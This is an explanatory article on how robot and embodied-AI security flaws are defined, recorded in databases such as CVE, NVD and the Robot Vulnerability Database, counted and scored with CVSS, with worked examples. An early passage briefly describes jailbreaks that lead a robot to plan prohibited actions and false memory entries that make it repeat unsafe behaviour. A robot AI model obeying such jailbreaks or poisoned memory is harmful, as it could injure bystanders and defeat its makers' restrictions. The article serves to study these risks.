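# Measuring security incidents and vulnerabilities in robots and embodied AI systems

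## What counts as a vulnerability, an incident and an accident in a robot?

Robot security is the part of computer security that deals with machines that sense and act in the physical world. Many of these machines, such as humanoid robots, robot vacuums and drones, are now embodied AI systems, meaning that AI software controls what they do. They contain ordinary computers and have ordinary programming mistakes, but the consequences can be different because someone who takes over a robot may be able to watch a room through its cameras or drive it into a person.

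Engineers distinguish *safety* from *security*. In the doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) relates safety to the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, and security to stopping the surroundings from disturbing the robot. Both are involved when someone tampers with a robot and it then hurts a bystander.

Measuring security problems in robots requires deciding what to count. The same programming mistake can appear in a list of vulnerabilities, a news story about hacked robots and an accident file, so adding up these records gives a meaningless total.

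### The parts that an attacker can reach

Mayoral-Vilches calls robots "networks of networks". Sensors send data to computers, the computers send commands to motors, and an attacker may be able to interfere at any point along the way.

A robot's lowest layer is its hardware, which includes circuit boards, ports, sensors and motors. Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs this hardware directly. Middleware sits above the firmware and carries messages between the robot's many programs. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is a free set of libraries, drivers and tools rather than an operating system like Windows. Its designers did not originally have security in mind. The second version, ROS 2, sends its messages by default through a communication standard called DDS, and in 2022 researchers published flaws in several DDS products. Flaws in such shared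 software can affect robots from many makers.

Most robots also have wireless links, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Many have a phone app for the owner, and many use a cloud service, meaning the maker's own servers, which pass messages between the app and the robot. A mistake in the cloud service can expose every robot the company has sold, and an attacker doesn't have to be near any of them.

The AI model is the newest target. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts the attacks by what the AI is doing: perceiving, reasoning, planning, acting and, in the most autonomous systems, remembering and using tools. Small changes to what a camera sees can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. A "jailbreak", a request worded to get around a model's restrictions, can lead a robot to plan an action that its makers prohibited. False entries in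 a robot's memory can make it repeat unsafe behaviour. Some of these attacks exploit what the model learned in training and need no programming mistake in the usual sense, so they fit awkwardly into lists built for software flaws.

### From a coding error to a public record

An imaginary company makes small wheeled delivery robots. Its technicians sometimes need to steer a stuck robot manually, so a programmer writes onboard software that accepts driving commands over Wi-Fi. The programmer forgets to require a password, and the company ships the robots.

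A *weakness* is a general type of mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard numbered list of weaknesses, and it has an entry for missing authentication on a critical function. It does not track which products contain each weakness. At this stage nobody has recorded the weakness in the delivery robot, because nobody knows about it.

A *vulnerability* is a particular mistake in a particular robot. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker could exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. For a robot, an attacker could harm confidentiality by viewing its camera images, integrity by changing its commands, and availability by stopping it from working. The definition does not mention injury. Making a robot run over someone's foot falls under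 integrity, as does altering a spreadsheet.

The same rules exclude some things that a robot's owner would regard as attacks. Physical attacks generally do not count unless the maker has built in or promised a defence against them, and neither does jamming a radio signal by brute force. A thief who levers open the delivery robot's lid or a vandal who jams its radio can therefore stop the delivery without there being a vulnerability to record. Insecure factory settings usually do count. The organisations that assign numbers must not decide a case solely on the type of technology, so AI products are not exempt.

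An older wording, still on the *Vulnerabilities* page of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic". This fits a missing password check better than a vision model that misreads a road sign. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) found that existing databases mixed up weaknesses, bugs and vulnerabilities, and that security organisations did not agree on when a bug becomes a vulnerability. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of means to reproduce reported flaws, which lets purely theoretical ones into the databases.

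A year after the launch, a security researcher buys one of the delivery robots and notices that it accepts commands from her laptop. She writes a short program that steers it. The program is an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability. People in the field call an exploit a proof of concept when its only purpose is to show that the flaw is real. The only records at this point are her notes and, if she sends one, a private report to the company. If the company's own engineers had found the flaw, they might have fixed it in a routine update and told nobody. The CVE rules encourage publication when a flaw could cause significant harm, but they forbid assigning a number to a flaw that nobody expects to make public.

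The researcher chooses *coordinated disclosure*, which usually means reporting the flaw to the maker, staying silent while it prepares a fix, and then publishing an advisory on an agreed date. The CVE Program does not require a particular policy, and people disagree mostly about how long the silence should last. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues adopted a limit of 90 days from first contact, modelled on that of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws. They argue that makers fix flaws faster under a deadline, which shortens the time during which attackers can use them.

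Fixed disclosure deadlines are difficult in robotics because robots are hard to update. Mayoral-Vilches describes patching in the field as "very rare", so attackers may learn of a flaw from its publication well before the robots are fixed. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis nevertheless firmly supports deadlines, and criticises the 2020 disclosure policy of Open Robotics, the organisation then responsible for ROS, for having none. It also describes robot makers who respond to researchers with legal threats. A researcher who is threatened may well drop the matter, and the flaw then goes unlisted.

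In the invented case the company cooperates, and several records appear at about the same time:

- **CVE.** The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE record names at least one product and states the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry.
- **CNA.** A CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation that may assign these numbers within a stated scope. Many are makers covering their own products; others are research groups, bug bounty firms or national response teams. If the delivery company is not a CNA, the researcher has to take the flaw to one whose scope covers it.
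- **NVD.** The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, takes in every CVE record and adds details such as severity scores and product lists. It used to aim to do this for all of them. Since 15 April 2026, as NIST (2026) announced, it has done so only for those that meet its priority criteria or that someone asks it to examine, so a little-known delivery robot might have a CVE number and not much else.
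- **CVSS.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity from 0 to 10. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues object that version 3 fails to capture how robots interact with people and their surroundings, and their database uses a robot-specific score beside it.

### Misuse and injury

Six months later, many of the delivery robots are still running the old software. Someone reads the advisory, connects to one on the street and drives it away. This is a *security incident*, meaning that someone without authorisation has accessed, controlled or disrupted a real system in use.

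The company operating the robot could record the incident if the robot logs who sent each command and somebody reads the log. Otherwise, staff see a robot that left its route, and they may well file a navigation fault.

If the misuse is discovered, the vulnerability may be added to a *known-exploited list*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps the best-known one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw in a real attack, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts also count, even against a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Each entry is a vulnerability, so the list doesn't show whether thieves used it to steal one robot or a thousand. CISA's definition of exploitation also refers to running "malicious code" without the owner's permission. Read literally,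 that fits poorly with a thief who sends ordinary driving commands to a robot that requires no password.

The list depends partly on people nominating entries, which they can do through a CISA web form. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to notify the designated national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, once they become aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product. The reference page *Actively exploited vulnerability* gives the time limit as 24 hours, with further notices due at 72 hours and once there is a fix.

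Suppose the thief steers the robot into a cyclist, who breaks a wrist. The hospital records a fracture, the police may record a collision, and an insurer may open a claim. None of them has much reason to ask who was controlling the robot, so the collision counts as an *accident*, meaning harm or damage from a machine without a known attacker. It becomes a security incident with an injury if an engineer later finds the thief's commands in the log, but remains an accident if nobody checks the log or the log no longer exists.

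Most robot accidents can be explained without an attacker. Mayoral-Vilches dates the first human death caused by a robot to 1979, and the reports attribute it to safety failings. But it is seldom possible to tell from an injury record alone whether an attack or a safety failing caused the injury.

### Demonstrations, and access to strangers' robots

A researcher who exploits a vulnerability to steer her own delivery robot into a shop dummy, and films the result, shows that the vulnerability is real and perhaps dangerous. This isn't a security incident, because she owns the robot and authorised the test. CISA similarly excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept from its definition of exploitation.

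People in the field often label vulnerabilities and research demonstrations as incidents. Mayoral-Vilches includes a table of "Notable Cybersecurity Incidents in Robotics" with 16 entries from 2014 to 2022, but the entries support at most one incident. Fifteen describe flaws that researchers or hobbyists found, or attacks that researchers built. One of these is Akerbeltz, ransomware for industrial robot arms that the robot security company Alias Robotics wrote and demonstrated itself. The remaining entry concerns private photographs, taken by a Roomba vacuum, that appeared on the internet. The table does not explain how they got there.

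Access to other people's robots is harder to classify, even when the person means no harm. In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that his login details also worked for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could access live camera feeds, microphones and maps of strangers' homes. He reported this to the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

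DJI's account is somewhat different. It says that its own staff found the problem in late January and that it released fixes on 8 and 10 February. According to DroneDJ (2026), DJI also says that two independent researchers reported the same flaw through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws privately. Reporting a flaw this way is ordinary coordinated disclosure.

Whether the DJI ROMO case was an incident depends on the definition. The robots were in strangers' homes, and their owners had given nobody permission. Under the plain definition, it was an incident if Azdoufal actually received data from the robots, but not if he only showed that he could have. Fortune (2026) describes him as reporting the bug "rather than exploiting it". Under CISA's definition, it looks like research. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy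 Breach* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI-related events, labels the case an "AI Incident" on the grounds that harm to privacy had already occurred. An AI system generated both the label and the reasoning, and the OECD does not present them as its official view. It is sensible to count such cases separately and say so, because classifying them either way changes the total when totals are small.

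Several people found the same flaw within a short time. Only DJI's server logs could show whether someone else had found it earlier and quietly used it.

### Looking for flaws and noticing attacks

That uncertainty affects every figure on the subject. A flaw is recorded when someone looks for it, has the skill to find it and decides to publish, while an attack is recorded only when someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. A long list of flaws in one maker's robots may therefore mean that a few researchers chose to study them, and an empty list of attacks may mean that nobody was watching.

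There is some reason to think that few people are watching. In a comparison of technologies, Mayoral-Vilches calls the checking of log files "established practice" in office computing and "non-established" in robotics. This is an expert's judgement and not a measurement, and Alias Robotics partly funded the research. It does match the puzzlement of a security engineer who asked on the Open Robotics forum, in *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?*, whether anyone was continuously checking working robots for signs of attack. (AMR stands for autonomous mobile robot.)

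Surveys of robot developers have revealed little about how common attacks are. Mayoral-Vilches reports a 2019 survey of 52 ROS users in which 9% had seen a cyber-attack, and a 2020 survey of 11 users of the drone software PX4 in which 27% had seen "security issues", which could just as well mean flaws as attacks. Even the 9% is hard to interpret, because attacks on robots could be rare, or they could be common but hardly anyone has the means to detect them.

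## Where are robot vulnerabilities recorded, and how are they counted?

Most public figures on robot vulnerabilities come from a handful of databases, and a flaw has to pass through several organisations before it appears in one. One recorded flaw, CVE-2020-10270, affected wheeled robots that the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes to carry goods around factories and hospitals. In 2020 Alias Robotics reported that people could take control of these robots through a control page whose default login details were widely known and appeared in old user manuals.

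### From the finder to the CVE list

The number dates from 10 March 2020 and the public record from 24 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020), a copy of the record in a European database set up as an alternative to the CVE list. The record is mostly the work of Alias Robotics, which found the flaw, scored its severity and issued the number, as it could do because it is a CNA. The only document that the record cites is an entry in the company's own Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD). MiR's only visible contribution is a remark that the flaw might affect three models besides the two that Alias Robotics had tested.

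Many flaws are never recorded, as the finder may not report them or the maker may not want to hear about them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) describe contacting Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, and being told that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws they found in three consumer robots.

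If a robot's maker is not a CNA, a finder who wants a CVE number can request one from MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list day to day and assigns numbers when no other CNA's scope fits. ROS developers did this for three flaws in 2019. When Mayoral Vilches and colleagues looked up the three records later that year, two were still empty placeholders, which a search for "robot" cannot find. The finders of at least one of those two flaws had already described it in public. The third record had a description and a few pointers to the code, but no severity score and no details of the system the finders had tested it on.

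Dates are unreliable too. MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of its own recent CVE records have inaccurate publication times, and it plans to retire the old system that caused the errors in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Anyone counting robot flaws by month should check the dates against the original advisories. In September 2026, CISA published a framework for better CVE data, which Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, linked to the rising number of records.

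These problems are not unique to robots. In *VDB Woes*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) lists slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common complaints about vulnerability databases in general. Jericho attributes much of the trouble to small teams doing work that never ends and takes more time every year.

### The backlog at the NVD

The NVD copies new CVE records automatically, usually within about an hour. It copied the MiR record within 25 minutes. Its analysts then add severity scores, product lists and other details, a step the NVD calls enrichment.

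The product list matters a great deal for robots. The CVE record for the MiR flaw lists one affected product, the MiR100. The NVD's analysts listed ten, including robots that other companies built on MiR's machines. A hospital that owned one of those robots could have found the flaw by searching for its product in the NVD, but not in the original CVE record.

This work fell badly behind in early 2024. At one point that year, 93.4% of newly submitted CVEs had gone unanalysed for months, according to a figure that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues take from the security company VulnCheck. NIST has been unable to clear the backlog, which it attributes partly to rising submissions, up 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity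 Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

In April 2026, NIST gave up enriching every record and began giving priority to vulnerabilities that are on CISA's known-exploited list, affect US federal systems, or are in software that the government classes as critical (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). It moved every backlogged record from before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, so the finder's score may now be the only one. NIST will enrich other records on request, but only "as resources allow".

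The change makes the queue look shorter than it is. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) tracked the NVD's published status counts and found only a trivial number of records marked as awaiting enrichment. The "Not Scheduled" count is more informative because it includes the old backlog.

The number of CVEs has kept growing, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 had appeared in 2026 by 18 November. At their record 2025 pace, NIST's analysts would process about two-fifths of that number in a year. In May, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) made recommendations and asked for an action plan within 60 days. In August, NIST opened a consultation with 30 questions about how to modernise the database, including how to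 use AI in it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) gives 13 October as the deadline for answers. The consultation did not restore full enrichment.

Robot flaws probably rank low under the new priorities. A flaw in a hospital delivery robot is unlikely to be on the known-exploited list, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the robot may well be neither in federal use nor classed as critical software. If the MiR flaw had come to light in 2026, its NVD entry might still list one product instead of ten. Counting robot flaws by NVD product name will therefore tend to give too low a total from 2024 onwards, which could make robots seem more secure when the cause is a shortage of analysts.

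### European, Chinese and industrial databases

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) in May 2025. It collects records from the CVE list, national response teams and makers' advisories, and gives each record an EUVD number in addition to any CVE number. Much of its content duplicates the CVE list, so it is more useful as a second place to look up a flaw than as a source of additional flaws to count.

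GCVE, which hosts the copy of the MiR record, is a separate European project. It launched in January 2026, after a lapse in US government funding nearly stopped the CVE Program in April 2025. It lets approved organisations issue identifiers without a central authority, and it gives each existing CVE record a GCVE identifier as well. The MiR flaw is therefore listed as CVE-2020-10270, GCVE-0-2020-10270 and RVD#2557, and merging the three databases without matching these identifiers would count it three times.

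China has two national vulnerability databases. The national computer emergency team runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), and a state security-testing centre runs the similarly named CNNVD. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the maker. This could matter more for robots than for most products, because Chinese companies lead the world in consumer robot hardware. A flaw that a Chinese researcher finds in a Chinese robot vacuum may appear only in a Chinese database, or in no public one. Nobody outside the system can say how often this happens.

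Factory robots may also appear in CISA's advisories on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. These advisories are useful for finding vulnerabilities in robot arms but of little use for robot vacuums. One advisory can cover several vulnerabilities and models, so the number of advisories is not the number of vulnerabilities.

### Searching for "robot"

None of the general databases has a reliable label for robots, so people counting robot flaws usually search by keyword. In late 2019, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues got 43 CVE entries for "robot", 14 for "ROS" and 892 for "Robot Operating System", and found that most of the 892 had nothing to do with robotics. The search engine had evidently matched the words separately and returned flaws in all sorts of operating systems, since every exact match for the phrase would also have appeared in the search for "robot".

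The shorter searches also return unrelated results. "ROS" is also short for the Rugged Operating System, which runs on Siemens network equipment. "Robot" matches web-crawler software such as RobotStats, which counts search engine crawlers' visits to a website, and chat programs that their makers call robots. It also matches ROBOT, a 2017 attack on encryption whose name stands for "Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat". In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the forum thread that launched the RVD, an Alias Robotics staff member complained that most results for "robot" were about this attack.

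Searches for the word "robot" also miss records that give only a model name or that describe a drone's flight software without using the word.

Two standard measures describe these errors. *Precision* is the share of the search results that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all the relevant records that the search finds. Suppose a database contains these eight records, all invented, along with thousands about office software:

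| Record | About a robot? | Found by "robot"? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot accepts commands without a login | Yes | Yes |
| Robot arm controller has a fixed password | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum app reveals floor plans | Yes | Yes |
| Website tool miscounts search-engine robots and leaks data | No | Yes |
| Customer-service chat robot exposes messages | No | Yes |
| Web server is open to the ROBOT attack | No | Yes |
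| K4 Pro accepts unsigned firmware (the K4 Pro is a walking robot) | Yes | No |
| Drone flight software accepts forged commands | Yes | No |

The search returns six records, of which three are about robots, so its precision is 3/6, or 50%. The database has five robot records and the search finds three of them, so its recall is 3/5, or 60%. The raw count of six is close to the true count of five, but only because the three irrelevant records nearly offset the two missed ones.

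Adding "drone" to the search would find the last record. Adding "firmware" would find the K4 Pro, but it would also find every router and printer with a firmware flaw, so precision would fall sharply. Recall also depends on which records researchers choose to count as relevant. If the database held a ninth record, about a message library that many robots use, counting it as a robot flaw would lower recall to 3/6 even with the same search.

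Precision is fairly easy to measure because someone can read the search results. Recall is much harder because it depends on records that the search missed. A researcher can estimate it by reading a random sample of the whole database, or by checking how many known robot flaws from another source the search finds. A published keyword count with neither check deserves little trust.

Searching by maker is also unreliable. The NVD lists five MiR models under the vendor name "aliasrobotics", the security company that found the flaws. A search for MiR's name would miss those entries, and a ranking of makers by number of flaws would include a company that does not make these robots.

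### The Robot Vulnerability Database

Alias Robotics created the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD) in July 2018 and announced it to ROS developers the following year. It is a public list on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a page for each flaw, and anyone with an account can submit or discuss one. According to Alias Robotics' *Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2018), an entry must concern a robot or a robot component, and whoever submits a vulnerability must provide proof. A *bug* is a flaw that might be exploitable, and a *vulnerability* is one that definitely is. Vulnerabilities have a 90-day disclosure limit, which can be extended by up to 14 days if a fix is on its way. The limit does not cover bugs, which people can post at any time.

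Some ROS developers thought the project was unnecessary. One asked in the launch thread whether robots needed their own system, given that cars, medical devices and factory equipment also have software that moves things. Another compared the idea to the makers of the Apache web server setting up a database just for Apache. They suspected that the CVE list had few robot flaws because hardly anyone reported them, and if so, the solution was to report more. Alias Robotics replied that CVE records lacked the detail needed to reproduce a robot flaw, that the process was slow and that the severity scores ignored physical harm. It said it wanted to complement the CVE list and planned to become a CNA, which it did.

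Both sides were partly right. A separate list cannot make people report flaws, but it can gather scattered records in one place. The two empty ROS placeholders also show that reporting to the CVE list was not always enough.

A more damaging objection was about how the RVD counted flaws. At launch it held more than 280, of which 236 were weaknesses in ROS 2, most of which automated tools had found. A ROS developer pointed out that some were in test code that never reaches users, and that one defect could have up to a hundred entries because the database had a separate entry for each package that used the faulty code. Alias Robotics acknowledged the duplication and said it was working on software to detect it.

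In their paper that December, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues reported 110 vulnerabilities, 61 of them in products from ABB, a large maker of industrial robots. They note that several of the ABB entries concern industrial technology more generally and need a closer look. They seem to be right, since the database's list of robot components includes a Wi-Fi card that ABB sold for solar inverters, so even a list meant only for robots includes products that don't belong on it.

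The RVD's last published totals, from 25 February 2023, are 241 vulnerabilities, 1,778 bugs and three other entries. Its size can therefore be correctly given as either 241 robot vulnerabilities or 2,022 robot flaws. Of the vulnerabilities, 224 were "open". Someone has to close each entry by hand, and may close it because the flaw has a fix or because the entry is a duplicate or a mistake, so the open count does not show how many flaws were still unfixed in real robots.

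The database now looks dormant. In November 2025, the newest open entries in the list that Alias Robotics keeps on GitHub were three from February 2023, and the most recent robot flaw before those dated from August 2020. The last known change to the project's files was in June 2024. Automatic checks of the CVE list and the NVD for new robot flaws were still on its to-do list. As a CNA, the company issued no CVE records in the 180 days to late October 2026. It still finds flaws, as its work on the three consumer robots shows, but it no longer seems to add them to the RVD or the CVE list. The RVD is a useful record of what a small group knew between about 2018 and 2020, but it contains very little about newer robots.

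Alias Robotics also sells robot security, including a protection product called the Robot Immune System, and says so openly. It therefore benefits when robots look insecure. Its findings can still be accurate, and the RVD is open enough for others to check its entries. The company's commercial interest is more likely to affect which robots it studies, how severe it judges a flaw to be and whether it counts a shared defect once or many times. VicOne, best known for car security, also sells robot security, so its figures need the same care. The Robotic Hacking Community's database, launched in December 2026, is newer than the RVD and also covers AI software.

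Mayoral Vilches and colleagues cite two maintainers of vulnerability databases who argued that most statistical analyses of vulnerabilities use seriously flawed methods, and that some are pure speculation meant to justify security budgets.

### One flaw, ten products

Vulnerability totals can easily grow because products from different companies can share the same flaws. UVD Robots, which makes machines that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, and Enabled Robotics, which mounts robot arms on wheeled bases, have both built products on MiR's robots. Some flaws in a MiR robot are therefore also flaws in their products.

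Radical Notion's *uvd-robots Vulnerabilities*, a page that gathers CVE records by vendor, gives 12 records for UVD Robots, and the same site's *enabled-robotics Vulnerabilities* gives seven for Enabled Robotics. Together, the pages cover at most 17 distinct vulnerabilities, rather than 19, because at least two records apply to both companies. The NVD lists both companies under CVE-2020-10270 and under a second record, which GCVE's *CVE-2020-10279* (2020) reproduces. If all seven of Enabled Robotics' records are also among UVD Robots' 12, the total is only 12. An exact count requires listing the CVE numbers and removing duplicates, and adding MiR's total without doing so would make the overcount worse.

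The second record concerns the operating system. Alias Robotics reported that MiR's robots ran a version of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, with default settings that suit desktop computers but are insecure on a robot. The NVD lists the same ten products for it as for the first. Counting just these two records in different ways gives very different answers:

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
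| CVE records | 2 |
| Different products in the original CVE records | 1 |
| Different products in the NVD | 10 |
| Sum of the totals for each NVD product | 20 |
| Sum of the totals for each NVD vendor name | 8 |
| Root causes | 2 |
| Robots affected | Unknown |

The number of companies listed for a flaw also depends on the database. For the Ubuntu flaw, the CVE record lists one vendor, the NVD lists four vendor names and the RVD lists six.

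*Counting by CVE record* is the most practical method because the numbers are public and duplicates are easy to remove, but someone has to decide what counts as one flaw. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues call the resulting distortion *abstraction bias*. They wanted a single RVD entry for each underlying flaw, so that a mistake in a shared encryption library would count once however many robots used it. Yet the three entries from February 2023 describe what appears to be the same problem in three companies' versions of the DDS messaging software. One could reasonably count this as one flaw in a shared design or as three flaws in separate programs.

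*Counting by product* helps an owner find out whether a particular robot has known flaws. It is a poor way to compare companies, because a maker that sells a robot in ten versions looks ten times worse than one that sells a single version.

*Counting by root cause* comes closest to measuring how many separate mistakes engineers have made. If five more robot makers shipped Ubuntu with the same default settings, there might be five more CVE records but still only one root cause. This method requires reading the technical details of each flaw, which are often missing from the record, and no public database of robot flaws counts this way consistently.

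*Counting by affected unit* means counting the machines that have the flaw, and it is the count most closely related to risk. The single DJI Romo flaw described earlier exposed nearly 7,000 vacuums, while a dozen flaws in a laboratory prototype might expose one robot. Counting the MiR flaws this way would require knowing how many units of all ten products are in use and what share still run software version 2.8.1.1 or older. The databases contain neither figure because CVE records describe products and versions and were never meant to track how many machines are in use.

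## How are robot vulnerabilities classified and scored?

Analysts classify robot vulnerabilities and score their severity because a simple count would give equal weight to a flaw that reveals a robot's serial number and one that lets a stranger drive it. Companies often use the scores to decide what to fix first.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). On 27 July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three flaws that Spanish researchers had found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports no solution for any of them.

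| CVE number | Problem | Weakness type | Score (CVSS 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi can open its web control panel without logging in | CWE-306, missing authentication for critical function | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-12990 | A modified app can join a session unnoticed while the real operator is connected | CWE-284, improper access control | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Someone on the local network can alter messages and lock out the operator | CWE-300, channel accessible by non-endpoint | 8.7 |

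An intruder can use the open control panel to watch the camera feeds, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and send commands, including the emergency stop.

### Sorting flaws by type, layer and access

The CWE type describes the programming mistake, regardless of the machine. A missing login on an online shop's administration page would also be classified as CWE-306. The type is therefore useful for comparing robots with other software, but it doesn't indicate how a robot could harm someone.

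CWE counts also depend on how specific the chosen entries are. The list is a hierarchy in which missing authentication is a kind of improper access control, so the Vision 60 can be counted as having one access control flaw or several. NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* explains that the NVD uses a shortened version of the list, while CNAs can choose any entry. If the public information is too limited to identify a type, the NVD uses a placeholder. Two charts of "the most common robot weaknesses" may therefore differ even if they cover the same flaws.

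The affected layer is often unclear. INCIBE describes CVE-2026-12989 as a lack of authentication in the phone app, but the flaw gives access to a control panel through the robot's Wi-Fi. An analyst could reasonably file it under apps, onboard software or wireless links. CVE records have no standard field for the layer or the type of robot, so whoever counts the vulnerabilities has to assign these categories and should publish the rules for doing so.

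Analysts also sort flaws by *attack vector*, which describes how close the attacker has to be. CVSS has four values for this:

- **Network:** the attacker can be anywhere that has a connection, including across the internet.
- **Adjacent:** the attacker has to be on the same local network or within radio range.
- **Local:** the attacker needs a way to run something on the machine, such as an account or a file that its user opens.
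- **Physical:** the attacker has to touch the machine.

CVE-2026-12989 has an adjacent attack vector. Vulnerabilities are also classified by whether an attacker needs an existing account or an action by the operator, and this one requires neither.

The usual categories for consequences are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and INCIBE rates the harm to all three as high. CISA also added a brief assessment to the CVE record. When the record appeared, CISA knew of no exploitation and considered the attack hard to automate, but judged its technical impact to be total.

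### Calculating a CVSS 3.1 score

CVSS turns several of these classifications into a number. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics, and the values of every metric except scope have fixed weights.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
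| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm extends beyond the flawed component's authority | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How badly the attack harms each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

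NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. When scope is unchanged, it has four steps:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
2. Combined harm = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
3. Impact = 6.42 × combined harm
4. Score = exploitability + impact, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the score. In the second step, each additional kind of harm rated high adds less to the combined harm than the one before. One high rating gives 0.56, two give about 0.81 and three about 0.91. When scope is changed, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50, the impact becomes 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before the cap and rounding.

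INCIBE scored CVE-2026-12989 only under CVSS 4.0, but its choices translate easily into version 3.1 as an adjacent attack vector, low attack complexity, no privileges required, no user interaction, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.835
- Combined harm = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
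- Sum = 8.708, which rounds up to **8.8**

This is very close to the published 8.7. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-43061 · Ghost Robotics · Vision 60* (2025) also gives 8.8 for an earlier Vision 60 flaw with the same eight values, so the arithmetic is right. The NVD lists the same severity bands for both versions, which are low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10). The flaw is therefore high under either version.

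An office file server with the same eight values would also score 8.8, because none of the values accounts for injury. The emergency stop affects the score only because it makes the robot unavailable.

The choice of attack vector can change a flaw's severity rating. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-43060 · Ghost Robotics · Vision 60* (2025) describes another earlier Vision 60 flaw, which involves unprotected sockets on the robot's body. Its published vector is "adjacent", with a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7. The scorer may have reasoned that an attacker who has plugged in a wireless device can then work from nearby, but someone has to touch the robot first. Under CVSS 3.1, the flaw scores 8.8 (high) with an "adjacent" vector and 6.8 (medium) with a "physical" one.

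### What CVSS 4.0 adds

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. The new version has eleven base metrics. It replaces the scope metric with separate metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. It also adds *attack requirements*, which covers conditions that must already exist in the target's set-up.

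CVSS 4.0 no longer uses a simple formula. According to CERT/CC, a US vulnerability coordination centre, scorers' choices place a flaw at a level in each of six groups, and a lookup table gives the score for that combination of levels. This makes it harder to work out a score by hand or see how much each choice contributed.

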